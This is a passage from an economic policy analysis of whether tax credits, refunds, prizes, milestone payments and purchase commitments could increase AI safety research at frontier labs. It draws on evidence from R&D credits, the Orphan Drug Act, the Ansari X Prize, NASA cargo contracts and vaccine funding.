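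A credit that the lab uses later is poor value for the public, because the delay reduces the credit's value to the lab more than its cost to the government. If the government can borrow at 4%, paying a dollar in six years costs it about 79 cents in today's money, but the example lab values that dollar at only 43 cents. A 25% credit used in six years therefore costs the government the same as a refundable credit of nearly 20% paid now, which the lab would value almost twice as highly.

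The usual objection to refundable credits is that most of the money would go to large companies. Pecoraro and colleagues estimate that if companies earned $12 billion of research credits in a year, they would use $8.7 billion of them within ten years even without refunds. Making the credits refundable would cost another $3.3 billion, and about 97% of that would go to large companies. Small, young companies would gain the most per dollar of research, but they do little of the country's research.

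Britain and Canada have limited some cash payments to smaller companies for this reason. Such a limit would exclude every frontier lab, so a safety credit would need different rules. Israel offers a precedent for paying larger companies. A law it passed in April 2026 gives some large groups a refundable research credit, with rates of 25% to 30% for certain businesses, according to EY's *Israel publishes incentives law for R&D activities* (2026).

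Paying credits in cash also encourages false claims. If a credit is refundable, a company that owes no tax can fake research and receive a cheque, whereas a non-refundable credit gives it nothing until it owes tax. Pecoraro and colleagues note that the British tax authority has warned of abuse and fraud in its scheme for small and medium-sized companies.

### A 25% credit for spending more than last year

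The most specific American proposal came in March 2025 from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It tried to get a credit for AI safety research into the budget bill Republicans were preparing, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). The final law restored the research deduction but contained no safety credit.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a tax credit of 25% of qualifying spending. To claim it, a lab would have to spend more on qualifying research than it did the year before. It would also have to publish its findings, with redactions for security, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The credit would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

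In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the plan with an invented developer called Matrix, which earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A credit worth 25% of that spending would cut Matrix's tax by $10 million, but Haykel treats the $10 million as income on which Matrix pays no tax. At a 21% rate, that saves only $2.1 million, or about 5 cents per dollar of research. This may be a slip, since the proposal is for a credit. Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for developers that lose money.

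The Matrix example applies the 25% to all the company's qualifying spending, not just the increase over last year. If Congress wrote the law that way, the example lab would get nothing if it spent $400 million last year and $400 million again this year. If it spent $401 million this year, it would earn a credit of just over $100 million, worth about $43 million to it even after a six-year wait. The lab would therefore have a strong reason to spend the extra million but little reason to spend more than that, because another million would be enough next year. The public would eventually pay about $100 for each extra dollar of safety work.

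A lab that already planned to increase its safety budget would get the credit without changing its plans. Each additional dollar it spent on safety would then earn the full 25%, or 10.8 cents for the example lab. But a lab that ran short of money and cut its safety budget from $400 million to $350 million would lose the whole credit in the year when its safety team most needed help.

The obvious fix is to pay the credit only on the increase. But each extra dollar the lab spends this year then raises next year's baseline by a dollar. If the lab's safety budget is growing, it earns 25 cents now and loses 25 cents of credit next year. It gains only from getting the money a year sooner:

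c − c / (1 + r) = c·r / (1 + r)

With a 25% credit and a 15% discount rate, that comes to about 3.3 cents per dollar, but only for a lab that can use its credits immediately. The example lab would gain nothing, because it can't use either year's credit until it starts paying tax. If it uses both in the sixth year, the 25 cents it earned and the 25 cents it lost cancel out.

A permanent increase in the safety budget does slightly better. The lab earns the 25 cents once and never pays it back, but it has to spend the extra dollar every year. For the example lab, the credit is worth about 1.4 cents per dollar of that spending.

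The lab could earn a much larger credit by shifting its spending between years. If it alternated between spending $300 million and $500 million, it would earn a $50 million credit on the $200 million increase every second year, without spending more on average. It might be able to do this by buying equipment or prepaying contractors in alternate years, unless the rules prevented it.

| Form of a 25% credit | Lab that can use it at once | Example lab |
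|---|---|---|
| On every dollar, used when tax is due | 25 cents | 10.8 cents |
| On every dollar, refundable | 25 cents | 25 cents |
| On every dollar, sold at 92% of its value | 25 cents | 23 cents |
| As income free of tax | 5.3 cents | 2.3 cents |
| Only on the increase over last year | 3.3 cents | 0 cents |

The values are for one extra dollar of safety work in a single year, at a lab whose safety budget is already growing.

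The original 1981 research credit compared each year's research spending with the average of the previous three years, and critics pointed out that spending more in one year made it harder to earn the credit in the next, as Andress and colleagues recount. In 1989, Congress switched to a baseline that used each company's research spending and revenue from 1984 to 1988. The 14% method uses a rolling average again but counts only half of it, so a growing company earns 14 cents of credit for an extra dollar of research and loses 7 cents over the next three years.

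A fixed baseline would work better for a safety credit, at least at first. If Congress set it at a lab's 2026 spending, an extra dollar would earn the full 25 cents without raising later baselines. But fixed baselines go out of date, and in AI that would happen very quickly. If the example lab was going to double its safety budget every year anyway, it would be spending $1.6 billion after two years, and the government would pay a credit on $1.2 billion of work that the credit hadn't caused.

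### A credit with penalties attached

*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a broader scheme. It argues that labs spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capability for every dollar they spend on safety. The example lab's ratio is 49 to one. Anthropic used 6% of its research compute for safety during one week in July 2026. If that week was typical, its ratio would be about 16 to one, not counting salaries.

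One proposal would create a special credit for safety research, offer incentives to customers who buy safe products, and take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. Its proponents think a credit suits the American political climate because it can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

An earlier draft also included escalating tax penalties and faster deductions for safety investments, according to Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed it. Faster deductions might have helped a profitable lab when companies had to spread research costs over five years, but companies can now deduct all domestic research costs immediately, which leaves little to speed up.

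The effect of the penalties also depends on the lab's tax position. If a lab has never used its credits, the government can cancel them, but there is no money to take back. A surcharge set as a percentage of income tax would cost a lab nothing in a year when it owed none. To affect OpenAI as much as Google, a penalty would have to be based on something other than income tax, such as revenue, or be a fixed amount.

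### Does the credit need to solve a money problem?

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) argues that a safety credit could influence AI labs even though they already have billions of dollars. It compares the safety credit with the one in the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which rewarded drug companies for working on rare diseases. Those companies weren't short of money either, but Arbel thinks the credit changed which projects they chose. He thinks a safety credit could do the same when a research director decides what to do with the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

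Arbel is right that a rich company can respond to a lower price. In the earlier testing example, the lab runs the tests if its leaders count each dollar of other people's losses as at least 29 cents. A 25% refundable credit lowers that threshold to about 16 cents, so a lab with slightly less public-spirited leaders would also run them.

If the lab has to wait six years for the credit, though, the threshold falls only to about 23 cents, or not at all if the credit applies only to the increase. So Arbel's distinction between choosing projects and financing them doesn't fully answer the objection. The lab's finances determine how long it waits for the credit and how heavily it discounts the delayed amount, and so how much the credit changes its choice. Drug companies that already paid tax didn't have this problem.

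The comparison with drugs is also imperfect because the 1983 law gave companies a second incentive, seven years of exclusive sales for an approved rare-disease use. A lab that finds a better way to detect deception in its models may have nothing new to sell, and under the Americans for Responsible Innovation plan it would have to publish the result for its competitors to use.

The research director may never benefit from the credit, either. The saving appears in the company's tax return, perhaps years later, while the director works with a fixed number of chips and staff. The company would have to pass the saving on by giving safety teams a larger budget. The credit would also be far too small when chips are scarce. In the earlier example of testing on chips that customers wanted, the lab needed $10 million to break even. A 25% credit on the recorded cost would pay $2.5 million, worth only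 about $1.1 million to the lab after a six-year wait.

### Which work would count

All these calculations assume that the government can tell safety research from other research. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists eight kinds of qualifying work: security, alignment, robustness and fail-safes, transparency, governance, data privacy, fairness, and research on how people and AI work together. Some of these are much closer to ordinary product development than others. For example, almost any improvement to a chatbot's interface could count as research on how people and AI work together.

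A legislator who wanted something stricter could borrow the rules of the existing research credit. The Internal Revenue Code requires research to be technological, to involve experiments, and to aim at a new or improved product or process. Improving reliability counts, so a good deal of alignment research probably qualifies already. But the rules exclude some of the work that a safety credit would most want to encourage:

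- Research after a product goes into commercial production doesn't qualify, which could rule out studying a model after its release.
- Routine testing for quality control doesn't qualify, so a lab would have to show that its safety tests were more than that.
- Social science doesn't qualify, which would rule out much research on governance and on how AI affects society.

If capability research qualifies more easily than safety research, the existing credit may already tilt labs slightly the wrong way.

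The credit's value also depends on which costs qualify. Wages and rented computers can qualify, but equipment that a company owns and depreciates doesn't. The example lab spends $100 million on safety researchers and $300 million on chips for them. Under these rules, a 25% credit could be worth up to $100 million, before accounting for any delay, if the lab rents the chips, but only $25 million if it owns them. Google and Meta, which own chips, would lose out compared with labs that rent. Research that a company pays outsiders to do normally counts at only 65% of its cost, so the rules would also make independent testing less attractive than testing by the lab's own staff.

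Even a perfect list of topics wouldn't separate safety from capability, because the same work often improves both. One of the main methods for making chatbots helpful came largely out of safety research. People compare a model's answers, and the lab trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This training made models less likely to produce harmful answers and also much easier to sell. Similarly, tools for seeing why a model made a mistake can help a lab fix dangerous behavior or raise the model's score on a coding test.

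Measuring results instead of spending doesn't avoid this problem. Arbel notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a lab could improve its score just by training a more capable model.

This overlap affects which projects a credit adds. Suppose the example lab is considering two projects that both count as safety research. One would also improve its products and bring back $1.20 for each dollar spent, while the other would mostly protect the public and bring back 60 cents. Both return less than the $1.30 the lab can earn elsewhere. A 25% refundable credit lowers the return a project needs to about 98 cents. The lab now does the first project for purely commercial reasons, but it does the second only if its leaders care enough about the public. A broad credit can therefore lead to new research that meets the definition but mostly adds to capability.

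A narrower credit could cover only work with little commercial value, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. That would waste less money, but the list of eligible work would soon be out of date, and tax officials would have to judge research that specialists disagree about. According to Narotzki, the 2025 draft recommends starting with broad categories that officials can verify and refining them as the field matures. However, labs may plan around the broad categories and resist efforts to narrow them.

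### Would labs bother to game it?

Arbel takes the overlap seriously and says that his article with Eyal-Cohen includes audits and a system for certifying claims. He also argues that labs would have little reason to cheat, because they already have every incentive to invest in capability. It would be irrational, he says, to design an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially if discovery would damage their reputation.

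A lab that spends $20 billion a year on research won't reorganise it to divert a few million dollars, but it could relabel existing work as safety research without reorganising anything. If its tax advisers can argue that $1 billion of existing reliability work qualifies, a 25% refundable credit pays $250 million. Preparing the claim might cost a few million dollars. Even if the lab had to wait six years for the money, the credit would be worth about $108 million today. The researchers wouldn't have to change their work or know about the claim.

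The damage to the lab's reputation might be small as well, because many of these claims would be honest.

Arbel's argument also weakens the case for the credit. If the subsidy is too small to be worth gaming, it is probably too small to change what a lab researches, since filling in a form is much easier than moving scarce chips and engineers to a different project. A larger credit would influence research more but also encourage more gaming. The publication requirement would help somewhat, because outside researchers could see what the public had paid for. But they couldn't tell from a paper whether the lab would have done the work without the credit.

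## What tax credits and grants did for loss-making and venture-funded firms

Economists estimate how a tax credit changes a company's spending by comparing companies that received one with similar companies that narrowly missed it. Companies short of cash respond strongly to support that arrives right away, while large companies with big research budgets seem to respond much less. Most of the companies in these studies were small, and none was a lab with tens of billions of dollars from investors, so the results may not apply to AI labs.

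### How research responds to its price

Economists measure the response with an elasticity, which is the percentage by which research spending grows when its price falls by 1%. (They usually write it as a negative number, but only the size matters here.)

Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on research and the government starts paying 20% of the cost. If the elasticity is 1, total research spending rises to $125 million. The government pays $25 million of that and the company still pays $100 million, so each public dollar buys a dollar of extra research. If the elasticity is 0.5, total spending rises to only about $112 million. The government pays $22 million, the company saves almost $11 million, and each public dollar buys about 53 cents of extra research.

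Older reviews put the elasticity at around 1, but more recent estimates vary widely. *How effective are R&D tax incentives?* (Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparisons of whole countries tend to give about 0.5, while several careful studies of individual companies give between 1.5 and 4. Much of the gap comes from which companies the researchers studied.

### Tax breaks that pay later

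Under the credit formula, a 25% credit is worth 10.8 cents per dollar to the example lab if the lab has to wait six years for it. That assumes the lab's managers calculate the credit's present value and act on it. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) gives a good reason to doubt this.

"Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior" studied a tax break that changed only the timing of deductions. American companies normally deduct the cost of equipment over several years. From 2001 to 2004 and from 2008 to 2010, Congress let them deduct a large part of it immediately. If a company bought $1 million of computers and could deduct half the cost up front, its first-year tax saving rose from $70,000 to $210,000, but its total saving stayed at $350,000. At a 7% discount rate, getting the money sooner was worth about $20,000, or 2% of the purchase price.

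Zwick and Mahon used tax records from more than 120,000 companies. They compared industries that buy long-lived equipment, which gained the most from the tax break, with industries that buy equipment they can deduct quickly anyway. The tax break raised investment in eligible equipment by 10.4% in the first period and 16.9% in the second, a large increase for such a small change in present value.

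Companies that could use the deduction to cut that year's tax bill invested about 3.8% more when the present value of their deductions rose by one cent per dollar of equipment. Companies with tax losses didn't measurably respond, even though they could carry the deductions forward.

The difference between profitable and loss-making companies showed up even among those within $100,000 of breaking even, which suggests that it wasn't just because loss-making companies have worse prospects and so less reason to invest. Among profitable companies, those with large stocks of past losses responded only about a third as strongly as those with small stocks, so a lab that becomes profitable after years of losses may still respond weakly.

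A separate rule let smaller companies deduct equipment immediately up to a yearly limit. Many of them spent within a few hundred dollars of the limit, and when Congress raised it, their spending rose to match. Companies with losses showed no such pattern.

These results are about equipment, and half the companies were smaller than the smallest in the standard database of listed American firms. A frontier lab's tax department would at least include a delayed credit in its forecasts. Still, 10.8 cents looks more like the most a delayed credit could be worth to the lab than a central estimate, because the people choosing projects may give it no value, as most of these companies did.

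### Credits paid in cash

Canada pays some research credits in cash to companies that owe no tax. In 2004, it let companies with taxable income between C$200,000 and C$500,000 in the previous year claim a credit of 35%, instead of 20%, on more of their research spending. Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2020), in *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending*, found that these companies raised their research spending by 17%. The effect was larger at companies that took the credit as a refund because they owed no tax.

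An earlier draft, Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe (2014), *Do Tax Credits Affect R&D Expenditures by Small Firms?*, covers 7,239 companies between 2000 and 2007 and estimates an elasticity of about 1.5. Spending on outside contractors rose by 36%, while spending on the companies' own research staff rose by only 12%. The average research payroll was about C$55,000, roughly one engineer's salary, so a company of that size couldn't use a small increase in its research budget to hire another full-time engineer.

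This study shows that companies without profits respond to cash. As the 2014 draft points out, nearly all the companies already qualified for cash refunds, so the study couldn't compare a refund with a credit carried forward. ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports research credits, cites the study in *New Evidence That the R&D Tax Credit Promotes Research* (2020). It goes a little too far in arguing that the response of companies without tax bills demonstrates the importance of paying credits in cash. The evidence that companies without profits ignore delayed tax breaks comes from Zwick and Mahon.

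Britain made a similar change in 2008, when it doubled the asset limit for its generous research tax relief for small and medium-sized companies from €43 million to €86 million. Newly eligible companies could deduct an extra 75% of their research costs instead of an extra 30%, and those making losses could exchange the deduction for cash.

Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2023), in *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2022), describes a sample of 5,744 companies. From 2009 to 2011, companies just below the limit spent about £63,000 a year more on research than those just above it. Before the change, companies in the sample spent an average of about £74,000 a year. The implied elasticity is about 4.1, but it could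 be as low as 1.4.

Companies that were short of cash accounted for most of the response. It was strong in industries where companies hold little cash compared with their capital, and there was no clear effect elsewhere. The tax relief mostly led companies that already did research to do more, and there was little sign that it led others to start. Part of the effect may reflect the financial crisis, when almost everyone found it harder to borrow, but the increase in patents lasted until at least 2015.

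A refund makes research cheaper and gives the company cash it may not be able to get elsewhere, and both studies measure these two effects together. The average Canadian company spent about C$83,000 a year on research, so another 15 cents of credit per dollar came to roughly C$12,000, which could decide whether a small company hired a contractor. A frontier lab's research would also become cheaper, but the cash would matter much less to the lab.

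### Start-ups and their investors

Grants can also help a young company raise private money. Sabrina Howell's 2017 study *Financing Innovation* compared start-ups whose applications the US Department of Energy had ranked just above and just below the cut-off for research grants. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a start-up's chance of later raising venture capital. The winners also produced more patents, and the effects were stronger at companies that were short of money.

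Howell argues that the grants helped because they paid for prototypes, which let investors see whether the technology worked. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need a government grant to show investors that their technology works, but a new company that wants to sell tests for dangerous capabilities might. Howell's finding is therefore better evidence for funding independent evaluators than for funding the labs.

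Governments have also given tax credits to investors. In a 2023 paper, Matthew Denes, Howell and colleagues studied the credits that 31 American states offered to angel investors, individuals who put their own money into young companies. The credits increased angel investment but had no significant effect on how many businesses started or grew. Some of the new money replaced funding the companies would have found anyway. Professional investors hardly responded, probably because they hope for the rare company that returns many times what they put in, and a credit is small compared with such a return.

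People who buy shares in frontier labs are making a similar bet on an even larger scale. A tax break for them would probably add little to the labs' total funding, and it would not direct the money to safety.

Clean energy is the best precedent for turning tax credits into cash on a large scale. Before 2022, wind and solar developers that owed no tax usually had to bring in a bank as part-owner so that the bank could use the credits. The Inflation Reduction Act let developers sell many of their credits directly to companies that owed tax, and buyers have typically paid somewhat more than 90 cents per dollar of credit.

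This shows that a loss-making company can get most of the value of a credit quickly. The amount of clean energy the sales added is harder to estimate, because the same law also extended and enlarged the credits. A safety credit might sell for less than a clean energy credit. A buyer can check that a wind farm exists, but tax officials could later decide that a lab's research wasn't really about safety. If buyers paid only 80 cents per dollar of credit, a 25% credit would be worth 20 cents to the lab per dollar it spent on the research.

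### Large companies respond less

Appelt and colleagues had unusually good data for comparing large and small companies. They combined research surveys with tax relief records in 19 countries between 2000 and 2021. They then looked at how research changed when a country changed its relief for companies of a particular size and industry.

The elasticity was about 1.5 for small companies that did relatively little research and essentially zero for large companies that did a lot. These large companies do more than half of the business research in the sample, so they lower the average. Across the countries with suitable records, a dollar of tax relief added about 60 cents of research.

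A frontier lab is large by this study's definition (at least 250 employees) and very research-intensive. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also young, and groups of younger companies had an elasticity about 0.5 higher than groups of older ones. Adding that to zero gives an elasticity of about 0.5 for these labs. This estimate is rough, because most of the young companies in the study were very different from OpenAI.

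The design of the relief affected how many companies claimed it. On average, fewer than half of eligible companies did. The share was about 8 percentage points higher where companies could get a refund and about 9 points lower where the relief covered only increases in research spending. Frontier labs have good tax advisers, so they would presumably claim any worthwhile credit.

Other studies have found larger effects on large companies. The Government of Canada's *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2021) used tax returns from 2000 to 2016 and estimated an elasticity of 1.31 for small companies, 1.01 for large ones, and 0.73 for large ones outside manufacturing. These estimates rely on differences between provinces, so part of the response may come from companies moving research to the provinces where it was cheapest. In the last four years of the data, when tax rates were fairly stable,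 the effect on large companies was no longer statistically significant.

*Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?*, a study of confidential American data, found that a 10% fall in the price of research raised research spending as a share of sales by 11% in the short run. In its simpler analysis, small and young companies didn't respond more than others. So it isn't settled that tax credits have no effect on large companies' research spending. But the estimates of 1.5 to 4 come from small and medium-sized companies, so it would be a mistake to apply them to a frontier lab.

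### The orphan drug credit

The credits described so far apply to research in general. A safety credit would try to steer companies towards one neglected kind of research, as the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 did for rare diseases. The Act let companies claim a tax credit for half the cost of clinical trials. It also gave them a period of exclusive sales, which makes the comparison with AI imperfect. Since 1984, a disease has counted as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans.

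*Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (Yin, 2006) compared rare diseases that qualified under the Orphan Drug Act with uncommon ones that didn't, before and after the law. The Act led to 68% more new trials a year for diseases that doctors already recognised as rare. A 50% credit halves the price of a trial for a company that can use it at once, so the increase implies an elasticity of trials to price of about 0.75. That figure is crude because it's based on the number of trials instead of spending, and it attributes the whole effect to the credit.

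The increase didn't last in the smallest markets. A credit makes a drug cheaper to develop, but it doesn't add patients who might buy it. Trials for the rarest diseases rose briefly soon after the law passed, probably because companies brought out drugs they had already developed and shelved. Yin (2008), in *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a sustained increase only for the more common of the rare diseases.

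This suggests that a tax credit would do most for AI safety research that nearly pays for itself. It would do least for research that no customer wants, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, even though a subsidy would be most useful there.

Companies also learned to qualify for the credit by testing drugs on rare forms of more common diseases. If a disease affected 250,000 people, too many to qualify, a company could test its drug only on a severe form that affected 150,000 and claim the credit. Doctors could then prescribe the drug to everyone with the disease. Yin calls this "balkanization" and estimates that it accounts for about a quarter of the trials the Act generated.

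Splitting a disease into smaller groups is sometimes medically justified, because a drug may work better in one of them. But Yin found that companies rarely split diseases that were already rare, and were much more likely to split those just over the 200,000-patient limit. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the official number of patients would suggest.

*The US Orphan Drug Act*, a critical review, counted 352 approved orphan drugs, of which at least 9% had become blockbusters and at least 14 were discontinued products that companies had brought back. The review says that the Act has in some cases led to "commercial and ethical abuses", but it recommends keeping the incentives and reforming the rules. The high sales suggest that some of the incentive money went to drugs that didn't need it, though they don't prove abuse, since a company can't always predict which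 drug will succeed.

### How much was relabelling

Some of the trials for newly divided diseases wouldn't have happened without the Act, even if they shouldn't have qualified. Others would have happened anyway under a different name, and Yin estimates that this relabelling made up at least 10% of the Act's apparent effect.

China taxed companies' profits at a much lower rate once their research spending passed a set share of their sales. Companies slightly below that threshold therefore had a very strong incentive to relabel other costs as research. Chen and colleagues (2021) studied companies around the threshold and found that about 30% of the additional research spending was relabelling, according to a summary by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues.

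The proposed 25% safety credit could create a similar threshold at last year's spending, and a lab might cross it just by counting more of its existing work as safety work.

The British and Canadian companies seem less likely to have just relabelled other spending as research. British companies that got the extra relief filed more patents, and those patents were about as good as before by measures such as later citations, which would be hard to achieve by relabelling expenses. In Canada, companies' other investment didn't fall when their reported research rose, as it might have if they had only relabelled costs, although that estimate was imprecise.

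A safety credit would probably be easier to abuse than any of these. Officials can check how many people have a disease, and companies still found a way around the limit on patient numbers. No comparable number separates alignment research from ordinary work on making a model more reliable, and there is no good equivalent of a patent count for measuring what the public got for its money.

### What a 25% credit might do at the example lab

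The example lab spends $400 million a year on safety. If s is the effective subsidy rate and e is the elasticity, its spending with the credit is:

400 / (1 − s)^e

For a refundable credit, s is 0.25. With an elasticity of 0.5, reported safety spending rises by about $62 million, to about $462 million. If 30% of the increase is relabelling, as in China, the lab does about $43 million of additional safety work.

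| Form of a 25% credit | Effective rate | Reported increase, elasticity 0.5 | After relabelling | Reported increase, elasticity 1 | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable | 25 cents | $62 million | $43 million | $133 million | $93 million |
| Used after six years | 10.8 cents | $24 million | $16 million | $48 million | $34 million |
| Only on the increase over last year | 0 cents | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

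An elasticity of 0.5 seems a reasonable middle guess for a young frontier lab. It could also be zero, in which case the refundable credit costs $100 million a year and adds nothing. An elasticity of 1 is close to the Canadian government's estimate for large companies and somewhat above the crude figure for orphan drugs.

In the middle case, the refundable credit costs the government about $115 million a year, or $2.70 for each extra dollar of safety work. Additionality is about 9%. The delayed credit is worse value, though it looks cheaper. Each extra dollar of safety work costs the government about $5.10, even after discounting the payment at 4% a year for the six-year delay. If the lab ignores delayed tax breaks, as the loss-making companies in Zwick and Mahon's study did, the government eventually pays $100 million for no extra work.

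A baseline would make the refundable credit much cheaper. If the government paid only for spending above a fixed $400 million, the same response would cost it about $15 million, at least until the baseline went out of date.

This estimate may deduct too little for relabelling. The Chinese companies had limited spending that they could pass off as research, while the example lab spends $19.6 billion a year on research outside its safety budget. If the lab also claimed the credit on the $100 million of ordinary reliability testing from the earlier example, the government would pay another $25 million. Each extra dollar of safety work would then cost the government about $3.25, and nearly three-quarters of the reported increase would be relabelling. Higher pay for safety researchers would take a further share.

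The true response could be larger than the table suggests, because most of the studies measure a company's whole research budget, which is hard to expand quickly. Safety is only 2% of the example lab's research, so the lab could double it by moving another 2% from other research. The orphan drug credit fits this argument, since it had a fairly large effect on a small part of the drug industry's research. But when chips are scarce, the credit would cover much less than a quarter of what the work really costs the lab.

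The example lab most closely resembles OpenAI. Like the Canadian and British companies that responded most, OpenAI needs cash, but a $115 million refund would hardly ease its shortage because it expects to burn billions in 2026. OpenAI would respond mainly to the lower price of the work the credit covers, and only if the credit came in cash.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams could use an ordinary credit quickly, but they most closely resemble the large, research-intensive companies for which Appelt and colleagues found almost no response. Anthropic is younger but isn't short of cash, and it might have to wait to use any credit that the government didn't pay in cash. xAI's response would depend on SpaceX's tax bill and how SpaceX sets its budget.

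## Prizes, milestone payments and purchase guarantees

A tax credit pays a lab for spending money on safety, whether or not the work succeeds, so the lab can easily relabel other spending as safety work. A sponsor can avoid this by paying for results, but it must then define success in advance.

A prize pays whoever succeeds once the work is done. Milestone payments release money in steps as a project progresses. An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet, at a set price, if it meets a specification. The three differ mainly in who loses money when the work fails.

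### The Ansari X Prize

Entrants for a prize pay for their own failed attempts. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a craft that could carry three people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Teams could replace no more than 10% of the craft's mass, excluding propellant, between flights. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004.

XPRIZE's *Mojave Aerospace Ventures Wins The Competition That Started It All* reports that 26 teams invested over $100 million. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid the entire cost of SpaceShipOne, an estimated $30 million, so even the winner spent about three times the prize.

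Prize supporters like this ratio because the sponsor got $100 million of work for $10 million. But a team with a 1 in 26 chance of winning had expected winnings of less than $400,000, and the average team spent nearly $4 million. The teams must have wanted something besides the cash, such as fame or a future business, and some might have built their craft without the prize.

The sponsor's main risk is paying for the wrong thing. The X Prize rules were clear, but they didn't require a craft that could make money. Virgin Galactic licensed the winning technology and flew its first commercial passengers in 2023, almost 19 years after the prize was won.

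When success is hard to define, the entrants bear that risk too. *pulling on ai safety with money*, a 2026 essay in favour of much larger safety prizes, describes a later XPRIZE contest in which the organisers added rules partway through and many teams dropped out. Several finalists met the objective criteria but did not satisfy the judges, and nobody won the grand prize. Teams that expect similar problems will spend less on the next contest.

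### Milestones and SpaceX

NASA took on more of the risk when it needed new spacecraft to supply the International Space Station. In 2006 it promised fixed payments totaling $278 million to SpaceX and $207 million to Rocketplane Kistler for steps such as design reviews, tests and demonstration flights. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Commercial Cargo* (2013), NASA paid for each step once it and the company agreed that the step was complete.

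Rocketplane Kistler had a promising design but weak finances, so NASA also set milestones for raising private money. The company missed them, and NASA ended the agreement in 2007 after paying $32.1 million, about 15% of the agreed total. NASA then gave the remaining money to Orbital Sciences, partly because Orbital already had enough cash to finish the project. According to NASA's history of the programme, the agency learned that a company's finances mattered at least as much as its technology.

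Milestone payments reduce a company's need for outside capital but don't remove it. SpaceX and Orbital paid more than half of their development costs themselves. SpaceHab, whose agreement with NASA provided advice but no money, pulled out in 2008 because it couldn't keep meeting its milestones from its own funds.

SpaceX nearly ran out of money that year. Its first three Falcon 1 rockets failed before the fourth reached orbit in September. In December, NASA gave the company a separate $1.6 billion contract for 12 cargo flights, or about $133 million a flight. Musk has repeatedly said this contract saved SpaceX. It probably helped a lot, although private investors had also put in $20 million that summer, and we can't know whether others would have invested without the contract.

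The size of the payments mattered as much as their form. The first award, $278 million, was nearly three times the roughly $100 million Musk had put into SpaceX. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to Dina, so $278 million would last it just over two days.

Milestone payments can also reward progress that doesn't lead to results. By late 2012, NASA had paid Orbital $910 million for development and cargo flights, though Orbital's spacecraft had not yet flown. The inspector general thought NASA had paid about $150 million of this too early. NASA replied that waiting to start on the hardware would have been riskier, and Orbital did reach the space station in September 2013. Still, a lab could collect a lot of money for safety plans and design reviews without making any model safer, so each milestone should require evidence that the final product will work.

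### The vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment addresses a different problem, which is that once a company has built a vaccine factory, a large buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this won't build the factory. If donors commit to a price beforehand, the company still bears the risk that its vaccine fails, but it has less reason to worry about the price.

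In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. Under the final terms, companies agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and they received another $3.50 from the fund on roughly the first fifth of those doses. A company that promised 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the annual target of 200 million, could therefore earn up to $225 million in subsidies.

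By 2020, three vaccines had qualified for the commitment and more than 150 million children had received one. Economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported an estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives, which includes any lives they would have saved without the commitment.

Critics and defenders disagree about how much the money added. Pfizer and GSK were already close to finishing their pneumococcal vaccines in 2007 because they could sell them in rich countries, so the purchase commitment can't have caused much of the original research. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that the two companies had received most of the subsidy and that donors should have bargained for lower prices. Defenders reply that the aim was to get companies to build enough capacity for poor countries. Kremer and colleagues point out that pneumococcal vaccine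 coverage in those countries caught up with the world average about five years faster than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The commitment probably sped up supply, but a comparison with one other vaccine isn't enough to estimate by how much.

### Operation Warp Speed

In 2020, the US government used milestone payments and purchase guarantees, but no prize, to get COVID-19 vaccines quickly. Under Operation Warp Speed, it committed well over $10 billion, and companies started manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

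The American government paid for Pfizer's and Moderna's Covid-19 vaccines in different ways. Pfizer, which was very profitable, turned down development money and took a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna, which had never sold a product and had lost $514 million in 2019, received $955 million for development as well as an order of about $1.5 billion. Regulators authorised the two vaccines a week apart in December 2020.

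The comparison is imperfect because Pfizer's partner BioNTech had a large grant from the German government. Still, a rich company could use its own money to work towards a guaranteed sale, while a company without profits got much of its money up front. The American government also paid for failures and delays. It promised Novavax $1.6 billion in July 2020, but Novavax didn't get American authorisation for two years.

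The government could write these contracts because it knew exactly what it wanted. A trial could compare how often vaccinated people and people given a placebo fell ill.

### Vouchers that biotechnology companies can sell

Since 2007, the US has also rewarded some drug companies with priority review vouchers. A company that wins approval for a treatment for a neglected tropical disease receives a voucher that cuts the target review time for another drug from ten months to six. Congress later extended the program to treatments for rare childhood diseases and for threats such as smallpox.

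A company can sell its voucher, so a biotechnology firm that loses money can use it much like a transferable tax credit. Buyers have paid between about $67 million and $350 million. Four extra months of sales can be worth that much to a company with a very popular drug.

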